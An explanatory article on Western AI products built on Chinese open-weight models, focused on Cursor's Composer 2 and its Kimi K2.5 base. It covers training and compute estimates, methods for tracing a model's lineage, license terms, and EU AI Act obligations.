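# Western AI products built on Chinese open-weight models

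## How a company builds a product on another developer's weights

Since 2025, several US companies have built products using language models from Chinese developers. A language model consists of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well and can carry out tasks. The leading US laboratories mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi) publish their weights for download, usually without the training data. Anyone with enough hardware can run these models, known as open-weight models, or train them further.

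Airbnb put Qwen into its customer-service agent, citing speed and price. Users suspected that SWE-1.5, a programming model from the US company Cognition, was based on GLM. The best documented case is Cursor, a US code editor with a built-in model that writes and edits code on instruction. Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and, after a user found evidence, confirmed that the model had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The company then described the training at length in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026).

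### Three arrangements that look alike from outside

When journalists write that a product "runs on" a Chinese model, they may mean any of three things, and the differences matter a lot to customers.

The product company may call the Chinese developer's online service. Each request then sends whatever the user typed or uploaded to servers that the developer controls. The developer can store that material under its own terms and its country's law, and it can change or withdraw the model at any time.

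A company can also download the weights and run them unchanged, on its own machines or on those of a Western hosting firm. User data then goes to the company and its host. The Chinese developer receives none of it, because the weights are a file of numbers that cannot send data back, and the developer cannot change the company's copy. Any political slant or planted fault that the developer trained into the model remains, wherever the model runs.

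The company can also train the downloaded weights further. The Chinese model is then the base model, and the result is a derivative model. Data flows as it does with unchanged weights, but the product company now decides how the model behaves and may change that behavior often. Cursor's product page, *Composer*, describes a method that uses real user interactions as a training signal and ships an improved version several times a day. A customer who worries about data or unannounced changes therefore has to ask Cursor and its hosts rather than Moonshot. The US firm Fireworks AI ran the model on clusters in the United States and Europe during part of Composer 2's training, according to the Cursor Research Team. The team does not state the location of the servers that answer customers' requests.

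### Renting, adapting or starting from nothing

A company that wants a capable model in its product can rent a closed one, adapt an open one, or train its own from scratch.

Renting a model is the quickest option. The company pays by the token (a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one), needs no training staff, and gets the best models available. But the supplier may also be a competitor, and a product that consists mainly of someone else's model has no good fallback if the supplier cuts off access. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both sell coding agents that compete with Cursor's editor. In August 2026, the month SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since extended the access without naming a new end date.

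Training a model from scratch removes the dependence on another developer and gives the most control, but few product companies can get enough hardware to do it. In June 2026, Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced a model of this kind with 1.5 trillion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. But he did so as SpaceX's partner, hours after SpaceX made its purchase of Cursor public, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西 (2026), in *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”*.

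Adapting an open model lies in between. On Sequoia Capital's podcast page for *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks explain that Cursor trained an open base model further because this yields a useful model without the long first stage of training. They also argue that weights have limited capacity, so a model that uses all of it for software engineering in one editor should be better at the job and cheaper to run. Better performance is plausible, but the claim about cost needs a qualification, since Composer 2 is as large as the general-purpose model it came from and each token takes about the same computation. Savings have to come from shorter solutions, faster methods of generating text, and not paying the developer of a closed model.

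For the customer the difference in price is large. Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, the prices in LMMarketCap's *Cursor Composer 2*. At its launch in March 2026, Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.6 was $5 and $25, ten times as much. Token prices can mislead, because one model may need three times as many tokens as another for the same job. Cost per task is the better measure, and there the advantage holds. In July 2026 Cursor published results on CursorBench 3.1, a test made from real sessions in its editor:

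| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 63.8% | $7.59 |
| Composer 2.5 (successor of Composer 2) | 63.2% | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 62.6% | $3.59 |

Composer 2.5 cost less than a sixth as much as GPT-5.5 high, the OpenAI setting closest to it in quality. The best model available scored almost ten points higher but cost more than thirty times as much. Cursor designed the test. It also sets Composer's price, so the last column shows what a customer pays rather than what Cursor spends to serve the model, which is not public.

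Companies build on Chinese models partly because of what is available. A company can adapt only weights that it can download, which rules out the leading closed models. Cursor's researchers name three candidates for a base model, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, all from China. They do not explain why no American model is among them.

### How Cursor chose its base

The researchers measured three properties of each candidate model that they expected to last through later training. They did not test how well each candidate already worked as a coding agent because, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, later training changes such skills so drastically that early scores predict little.

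Cursor compared the candidate models on coding knowledge, state tracking and perplexity. To test coding knowledge, its researchers wrote questions based on moments when earlier Composer models had to open a library's source code or search the web. State tracking is the ability to reconstruct a file after a long series of edits, and the score is the average distance in characters from the correct file, so lower is better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Cursor fed each candidate its own private code, which no outside developer should have had in its training data, and added up the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(token | preceding text). The better a model predicts the code, the lower the total.

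| Candidate | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State tracking (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

Kimi K2.5 did best only on the knowledge test. DeepSeek's model was clearly ahead on the other two tests, and Kimi's prediction error on Cursor's code was about 18% higher. The researchers justify choosing Kimi by its generally strong performance and by other factors, such as how efficiently it ran on Cursor's systems. The choice was therefore partly a matter of engineering convenience, and another company could reasonably have picked DeepSeek's model based on the same results.

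Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters. For each token, a routing component selects a few of the model's many sub-networks, so only 32 billion parameters are active. The hardware has to hold all the parameters in memory, but the computation per token depends on the active ones.

### What Cursor did to it

Training began with continued pretraining, in which the base model kept learning to predict text, mostly code. Cursor used most of this stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens so that the model could handle large projects, and a brief final phase used worked examples of particular coding tasks. Cursor ran the training on Nvidia B300s. The model's prediction error (loss) on Cursor's own code fell steadily throughout.

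Cursor used a smaller Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, to test whether better prediction of code makes a better agent. The researchers gave three copies a small, a medium and a large amount of continued pretraining, then put them all through the same short round of training on examples and the same reinforcement learning. Copies with lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher reward after it. Three results from one small model are thin evidence for a general rule, but they were enough to justify the expense of continued pretraining on the large model.

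Cursor then used reinforcement learning (RL) to teach the model to act. It built simulated sessions of its editor, with the same tools as a user's session for reading and editing files, running commands, and searching the code and the web. The model attempts each task several times. Each attempt i receives a score r_i, and the weights move towards the attempts that beat the group's average, as measured by r_i − mean(r). Many laboratories also divide this difference by the spread of scores within the group. Cursor does not, because the spread is tiny when every attempt is equally correct, and dividing by it would let trivial differences in style cause large changes to the weights.

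Scores depend on more than correct code. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort,

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q)),

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the curve's shape. The slope of this function is (1 + kx)^(−q), which starts at 1 and falls as x grows. An extra step on an easy request therefore costs the model more than an extra step deep into a long one, so it learns to answer small questions fast and to keep working on hard ones. Other rewards cover style and communication, and the researchers added some when odd habits appeared in training. At one point the model began to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

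Researchers disagree about what RL contributes. Sceptics argue that it mostly teaches a model to produce reliably the solutions it could already find occasionally, in which case the base developer would deserve most of the credit for the final product. The test is to give a model K attempts at each task and count a success if any attempt works. If RL only made the model more reliable, its average score should rise while this best-of-K score stayed flat. Cursor's researchers found that both scores rose during training, and they conclude that the model learned to reach correct solutions it had not reached before. This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptical view in this one case, but it doesn't show how to divide the credit between Cursor and the base developer.

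### The result beside the untouched base

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's own figures | none | 73.0 | 50.8 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4, run by Cursor | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 |

How much Cursor's training added depends heavily on the test. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of repair tasks from public software projects, Composer 2 scores less than a point above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi, and Cursor's researchers call the two models similar. On Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a command line, the gain is about 11 points by Moonshot's figure and 14 by Cursor's. The gain is 25 points on CursorBench, which draws its tasks from the working sessions of Cursor's own engineers and runs in the environment the model trained in, so a large gain is unsurprising.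 That gain is real for people who use Cursor, but it does not show a general jump in ability over Kimi.

### Whose compute is in it

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the final model's compute, according to Tessl's *with composer 2 cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing*. To convert that share into absolute numbers, we can use the standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two for the prediction and four for the correction. Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and using about 15 trillion more to turn it into K2.5, for a total of roughly 30 trillion.

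6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations

If that is a quarter, Cursor's part was about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations and the whole about 2.3 × 10²⁵.

The estimate for the base is fairly reliable, though it omits Moonshot's own RL and the extra computation for long sequences. The estimate for Cursor's part, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, is much less certain. It relies on one rounded share, which Robinson gave while critics were calling Composer 2 "just" Kimi with RL on top, and Cursor's researchers published no token counts or totals to check it against. Plain pretraining with that many operations would cover about 90 trillion tokens, three times what Moonshot used, and a continued-pretraining run on code is very unlikely to have been that long. Either most of the operations went into RL, where the model generates huge numbers of attempts before it learns from them, or Robinson calculated the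 share in chip-hours. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does, so Cursor's share would look larger in chip-hours than in operations.

Nor does a share of compute measure a share of the achievement. Without the first quarter there would have been nothing to train.

### Composer 2.5 and after

LLMReference's *Composer Models by Cursor (Anysphere)* dates the next model, Composer 2.5, to May 2026. It starts from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, but Cursor now puts its own training at 85% of the compute. The company's chart shows Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 as separate parts of the remainder, which supports counting both in the estimate above. On the same assumptions, Cursor's training took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly double the figure for Composer 2. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, up from 61.7% for Composer 2, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual,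 up from 73.7%. Because the two models share a base, these gains come from Cursor's training and are clearer evidence of what the company can do than any comparison with Kimi.

Cursor has changed its owner and name as well as its base. On August 14, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company, and on November 30 the editor was renamed Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Grok is the model family of SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. Grok 4.5, released in July, was the first that SpaceXAI trained together with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). About three weeks earlier, Truell had promised the 1.5-trillion-parameter model within weeks, so Grok 4.5 is probably that model. Grok 4.7, released on September 21, has a "new, larger base model" than Grok 4.6 (SpaceXAI, 2026, *Introducing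 Grok 4.7*). These models are unlikely to have a Chinese base, because Truell announced training from scratch, but that is the companies' own account.

As of early December 2026, Composer 2.5 is still the newest Composer model, and it is still built on Kimi K2.5, which was developed in Beijing. Cursor has promised a much larger model, trained from scratch with SpaceXAI using ten times the total compute, but has not given a release date. For now, Grok Build customers can use Grok 4.7 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, or Composer 2.5 at $0.50 and $2.50.

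## How to tell which model a product is built on

Customers of Cursor or Airbnb can see a model's replies but not its weights, so they have to identify the model from what the company says, what its software accidentally reveals, or clues in the replies. Clues in the replies have not settled any of the cases below, though press reports often treat all three kinds of evidence alike.

### What companies have said

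In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company's customer-service agent used 13 models, from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and open-source developers. "We're relying a lot on Alibaba's Qwen model," he told Bloomberg (Lung, 2025, *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app*). He added that Airbnb seldom used OpenAI's newest models in production because others were faster and cheaper.

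This confirms that Airbnb used Qwen, but not which version, for what share of requests, or on whose servers. Chesky didn't say whether Airbnb had trained Qwen further, so counting the company among the makers of derivative models would be a guess. *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* (Chen, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that he was still defending the use of Qwen in May 2026.

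In August 2026, Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI tools to law firms, disclosed how it built its Tenet model. The *Tenet Research Preview* names Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the base and describes reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks, using roughly 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. Harvey left Kimi's own weights unchanged and trained a much smaller set of additional weights alongside them, a technique known as LoRA. On Harvey's own legal benchmark, Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as plain Kimi K3. Harvey and its partners also trained experimental models from GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B.

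Fireworks AI, which helped train Tenet, names the same base model. Neither Fireworks nor Harvey has an obvious reason to falsely claim a Chinese base while US politicians are attacking companies for using Chinese models, so Tenet's origin is about as certain as a product's origin can be. It is less clear how many customers use Tenet. Harvey called it a research preview and was still talking about moving the work into production.

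A company can also be wrong about which model its supplier provides. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial resellers that advertised well-known models, in which 45.83% of identity checks failed. A company's statement about which model it uses is therefore more reliable if the company downloaded the weights itself than if it buys access through a middleman.

### The identifier in Composer 2's traffic

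Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 in March 2026. Within hours a developer who goes by Fynn had routed the editor's traffic through a server on Fynn's own machine and found the name of the model that the editor was requesting. VentureBeat gives it in full:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company behind Cursor. "kimi-k2p5" means Kimi K2.5, with "p" standing for the decimal point, and "rl" means reinforcement learning. *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026) interprets "0317" as a date and "s515" as a training step. This is a good guess, since Composer 2 came out on March 19. "Fast" probably marks a version that runs at higher speed.

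Engineers type these model names by hand, and nothing ensures that they match the underlying weights. The name was still strong evidence that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, because a company has little reason to name its own model after somebody else's. But the evidence was incomplete, and Fynn's conclusion that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" left out the continued pretraining.

Lee Robinson of Cursor acknowledged the Kimi base within hours, and co-founder Aman Sanger said that not naming it from the start was a mistake. Moonshot's head of pretraining commented publicly on the similarity of the tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens) and questioned whether Cursor had complied with the license. Two colleagues wrote that Cursor had no authorization. All three later deleted their posts. But on March 20 Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and described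 an "authorized commercial partnership" through Fireworks, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces.

Others can't count on repeating Fynn's method. Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again for Composer 2.

### SWE-1.5 and the unnamed open model

Cognition, which owns the code editor Windsurf, released SWE-1.5 on October 29, 2025. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) gives the model's size as "hundreds of billions of parameters" and its speed as up to 950 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, but does not name the model it was built on. Elsewhere, Cognition referred only to a "leading open-source base model". Willison (2025), in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, singled out that phrase as evasive and later added that he thought the base was GLM.

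The evidence for GLM-4.6 in particular is circumstantial. Z.ai's official account reposted the SWE-1.5 launch announcement with congratulations. GLM-4.6 has about 355 billion parameters, which fits Cognition's description. Cerebras planned to promote GLM-4.6 as a main offering from November 5, a week after SWE-1.5 appeared on its chips. Cerebras was therefore probably already running GLM-4.6's architecture at high speed when SWE-1.5 launched.

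KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest releases* states that Windsurf "confirmed" Z.ai as the supplier. Its only evidence is Z.ai's repost, which is not a statement by Windsurf or Cognition. Z.ai may not have had inside knowledge either, because GLM's license lets anyone build on the model without telling its developer. In March 2026, *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* still described GLM-4.6 as the community's inference. The base is certainly an open-weight model, since Cognition said so. It is most likely GLM, though the exact version is less certain.

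Cognition has kept building on open models. According to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition* (2026), SWE-1.7, released in July 2026, is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code. That makes it a little more plausible that SWE-1.5 has a Chinese base model, but does not help identify which one.

### Composer 1 and the trouble with clues

The evidence is weakest for the first Composer, also released on October 29, 2025. Cursor did not say whether it had trained the model from scratch. When a Hacker News user asked whether it was a fine-tuned open model, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the team's main focus was reinforcement learning. Some users saw Chinese text in the model's output, and some thought its tokenizer resembled DeepSeek's. Others suggested that the base model was Qwen.

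Chinese text in a product's output is poor evidence that it is built on a Chinese model. Nearly all large models train on many languages, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results doesn't penalize switching between them. Users of OpenAI's o1 also saw it switch to Chinese while reasoning.

Tokenizers are better evidence, but any developer can adopt a published tokenizer and train new weights with it. Closely related models can also split or package text differently. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026) tested whether the token count a service reports for a prompt reveals the model's family. Its matching rule separated related from unrelated models perfectly on the 12 pairs used to tune it. Only six of 12 new pairs gave usable data, and the rule recognized two of the four related pairs among them. It wrongly linked neither of the two unrelated pairs, but two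 pairs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate.

A more careful version of the method did work on Ox Alpha, a model that an anonymous developer offered on the platform OpenRouter in August 2026. Xi sent the same texts to Ox Alpha and several candidates, then calculated the difference between Ox Alpha's token count and each candidate's. If two models share a tokenizer, the difference should stay constant from text to text, because it comes only from hidden instructions of fixed length.

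| Candidate | Difference on short prompts | Difference on the full set, with long texts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 5 |

Three unrelated models looked like matches when token counts were compared on short prompts alone, but the full set of prompts left only GLM. Three days later, Z.ai revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. The token counts were enough to identify only the GLM family, and Xi narrowed it to the 5.3 line using other published settings, such as the maximum input length. About 300 attempts by users to get the model to identify itself produced no credible answer, and local copies of models from the same family sometimes answer that they are Claude.

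Writing style has also become unreliable because of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested whether leading models could name the laboratory behind a text. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the source of most texts from Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, but attributed nearly all texts from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. It attributed most texts from Qwen3.8 27B and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 to GPT. US agencies have reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which would explain why its texts were mistaken for Claude's. Someone judging by style might therefore think Harvey's Tenet is built on Claude, even though its base is certainly Kimi K3.

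As of March 2026, Cursor had still not named the base model of Composer 1, which Composer 1.5 had reused. The public clues are not enough to tell whether it is Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek or something else.

### Testing a model by its answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a statistical test. It needs only a model's answers and works as follows:

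1. Choose up to a few thousand short prompts whose next word is hard to guess. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost every model continues it with "be".
2. Send them to the suspect, to the candidate base and to a set of control models, which do similar work but are not ancestors of the suspect. Keep only the first token of each answer.
3. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the candidate give the same token, and the same share μᵢ between the suspect and each control.
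4. For each control, check whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than chance would explain. Conclude that the suspect derives from the candidate only if the candidate beats every control.

Suppose a suspect agrees with Kimi on 40% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest of ten controls on 34%. The gap in standard errors is

z = (0.40 − 0.34) / √(2 × 0.37 × 0.63 / 1,000) ≈ 2.8,

and chance alone would produce one that large about three times in a thousand. Ten controls mean ten opportunities for a fluke, so the test tightens the usual 5% limit, to 0.5% for the strictest comparison. This suspect would still fail to clear its name. With only 100 prompts the same percentages would give z ≈ 0.9, and the test would find nothing.

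Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 public models. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of the derivations it reported were real (precision), and it found 80 to 90% of those that existed (recall). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test began to detect similarities that had causes other than derivation. The 5% limit doesn't prevent these errors, because it covers only those that arise by chance from the choice of prompts.

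The choice of controls matters even more. With four controls picked at random from a mixed collection, precision fell below 10%. A fair test of a coding product needs other coding models among the controls. Otherwise, ordinary similarities between coding models will look like evidence that one was built on the other.

The method would face three difficulties with Composer. The models in the study had at most 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has a trillion. The product company may offer the model only inside its own editor, as Cursor and Cognition did at launch, and an editor typically adds instructions that change the first token. Heavy further training can also change a model's answers so much that the test misses the connection to its base. For example, *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that Code Llama, which Meta made by training Llama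 2 further on code, gave answers that differed more from Llama 2's than did those of two models that share no weights with Llama 2.

Later tests remove some of these limits. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that starts with a pool of candidates and checks whether any is unusually similar to the suspect model. If so, it sets the closest one aside and repeats the check until none of the rest stands out. With enough prompts, and under the method's statistical assumptions, the models set aside include every true ancestor at a chosen confidence level. At the 95% level, with two ancestors among 50 candidates, the method found both in 96% of cases and named 2.1 models on average. But the models tested were smaller still, at up to 3 billion parameters.

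*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) replaces random prompts with prompts designed to trigger token choices unique to one base model. It reports almost no false positives across five base models and about 700 suspect models, but the method could be less effective on commercial services that limit access.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of 165 models on OpenRouter, provides the most realistic figures for commercial services. It compared how often each model gave particular one-token answers and assigned 59.5% of the models to the right family, against 18.4% by chance. Checking whether a service runs the exact model it advertises was easier, with an error rate of 7.3% at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. The 59.5% figure is more relevant to a derivative that its maker has trained heavily and renamed, though it is probably optimistic for that case.

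### Testing the weights themselves

Tests on weights are far more reliable. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. Two models trained from separate random starting weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance, while a model trained from another's weights inherits its order.

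Zhu and colleagues use this fact in a test that pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the units' original order. The test converts that correlation into a p-value, the probability that independent models would match at least this closely, and combines the results across layers.

The test found all 69 related pairs among 21 models with the same architecture, with p-values too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent. It also linked Miqu, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2. It did not flag two models as related when the researchers had trained them on the same data from different random starts. Distillation does not cause false matches either, because copying another model's answers does not copy the order of that model's units.

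The test unmistakably linked Llemma, a mathematics model, to Llama 2 even after further training on 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Cursor's training of Composer 2 was far heavier relative to its base model, but the part spent on generating attempts does not change the weights, so the inherited order may well have survived.

A company could hide a base model from this first test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that compares two sets of connections that have to be shuffled together. It doesn't give exact p-values, but it still detected a relationship after the researchers had retrained individual layers from scratch. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) offers another test that still works after such changes and separates true descendants from distilled models. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compared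 more than 110 pairs of open-weight models and could also distinguish close relatives built on the same base.

None of this helps an outsider identify the base of Composer or SWE-1.5, whose weights are secret. An auditor with access to the weights could probably do so quickly, provided the right base was among the candidates. Even then, a match between two models doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) makes the same point about comparisons of outputs, which give the same result whichever order the models are compared in. Release dates usually show which model came first.

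### How common the practice is

The most frequently repeated figure, that 80% of US startups use Chinese models, misstates an estimate by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He told *The Economist* in 2025 that a startup pitching to investors with open models had about an 80% chance of using a Chinese one. He later explained that perhaps 20 to 30% of startups used open models at all, which would put the share using Chinese models at 16 to 24%. These estimates are one investor's impressions rather than survey results, and Casado did not distinguish companies that train a Chinese model further from those that run it unchanged.

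KrASIA, citing the Chinese cloud company PPIO, reports that GLM's usage share peaked above 10% in the third quarter of 2025 and that Kimi's was between 2% and 5%. KrASIA does not define the total, but the surrounding figures concern OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. OpenRouter traffic excludes businesses that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and those that run models on their own machines. It also doesn't count derivatives like Composer, whose users never request Kimi by name.

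The closest thing to a count of derivatives for 2026 covers models rather than users. According to the Global Times article by Chen, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, reported in August that some US releases above 100 billion parameters that year had built on Chinese models or used other material from Chinese laboratories. Its example is Inkling, a 952-billion-parameter model from the US company Thinking Machines. "Other material" could include training data, so a model in this group may contain no Chinese weights. The count also covers only published models, so it leaves out Composer, SWE-1.5 and every other product whose maker keeps the weights private.

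## What the company must disclose and what a buyer should check

Cursor disclosed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only after a developer had discovered it. A company may have to name its base model under the model's license, EU law or a government's terms for buying software. For Cursor, the most direct source of this duty was Kimi's license. The licenses for DeepSeek's model and GLM would not have required the disclosure.

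### The license on the weights

Z.ai and DeepSeek publish their recent models under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as copies carry the copyright notice. Many Qwen models come under Apache 2.0, which adds a patent grant and requires anyone who passes on a changed copy to mark the changes. These conditions apply only when a company distributes copies, so one that keeps the weights on its servers and sells only the answers doesn't have to tell its users anything under either license. If Cognition built SWE-1.5 on Z.ai's GLM-4.6, it broke no license term by not saying so.

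Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds a condition to the MIT text. A company must "prominently display" the model's name in the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model or a derivative work and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The K2.5 version of the clause, which a forum user copied into *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*, requires the name "Kimi K2.5".

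Cursor was far above the revenue threshold. In November 2025 the company said its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, and press reports put it at about $2 billion by the time Composer 2 launched. Customers use Composer inside the editor, which has the user interface the clause refers to, so on the license alone Cursor should have shown its users the words "Kimi K2.5" from the first day. Cursor could argue that the product in question is Composer rather than the whole editor, and Composer's separate revenue is not public.

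Cursor may have had separate permission, because a copyright owner can offer anyone different terms. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Moonshot described an authorized partnership through Fireworks AI, so a license dispute over Composer 2 is very unlikely. It's unclear from Moonshot's statement whether the agreement waived the display requirement, existed before the launch, or covers later models such as Composer 2.5. Another company that gets Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks can't assume it has the same permission.

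The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* is stricter. It keeps both display thresholds and adds a rule for "Model as a Service" businesses, which give customers access to a model and meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 or its derivatives if it or any affiliate runs such a business and the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Neither rule applies to purely internal use, or to use through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot no longer calls the license "modified MIT".

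| License | Models | Must a large product show the model's name? | Is a separate agreement needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Recent GLM and DeepSeek models | No | No |
| Apache 2.0 | Many Qwen models | No | No |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 and K2.5 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 License | Kimi K3 | Yes, with exemptions | Yes, for larger groups that sell model access, with exemptions |

The K3 license doesn't treat a code editor as a Model as a Service business, because it excludes end-user products with a model built into particular features. Its Model as a Service terms could still apply to Cursor through the word "affiliates", since SpaceX now owns Cursor and SpaceXAI sells developers access to Grok. Cursor would therefore probably need Moonshot's agreement to build on K3, unless it went through a certified partner. The K3 license doesn't apply to Composer 2.5, which is built on K2.5.

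### The EU's one-third test

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name. In 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

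The test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model, or more than a quarter of the total. Cursor put its own share of Composer 2's compute at about three quarters, which is three times the original model's compute and nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5 it claims 85%, which is 17 times the threshold. Cursor may have counted chip-hours rather than operations, which would inflate the ratio, but probably not ninefold.

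Harvey's Tenet, by contrast, almost certainly stays below the line for Kimi K3. Even if its roughly 150 B300 chips had run for two months at their full theoretical speed, about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would have performed about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. In practice, chips reach well under half that speed. A third of the estimated compute of Kimi K2.5, a much smaller model than K3, is already 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

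Cursor has two possible arguments against being a provider. The first is that its modification didn't significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this is the underlying test and that the compute figure is only an indication. This argument looks weak because Composer 2 barely beats Kimi on one public coding test but is well ahead on two other tests. The better argument is that a model trained for software engineering in a single editor isn't general-purpose. The Commission presumes that a language model trained with more than 10²³ operations is general-purpose, but allows exceptions for models without significant generality.

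Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* mentions a fallback that replaces the original model's compute, if unknown, with one of the Act's fixed thresholds, 10²³ or 10²⁵ operations. Cursor's estimated 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations exceed a third of either threshold, so not knowing the original's compute would not help Cursor.

Most of what a provider must produce is not public. It must keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office, give information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For a company that modified a model, the Commission limits the documentation to the changes and the new training data. The Commission's FAQ lists no separate duty to tell users which base model a product uses. The published summary comes closest, because the Commission's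 template has a field for the earlier models that a modified model depends on. If Cursor is a provider, its summary should therefore name Kimi, though few customers are likely to read it.

Heavier duties may also apply if a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5 is below this threshold, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴, but Composer 2 is above it, at about 2.3 × 10²⁵. Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if Cursor's own training used less than a quarter of the compute estimated for it. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights, although it may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

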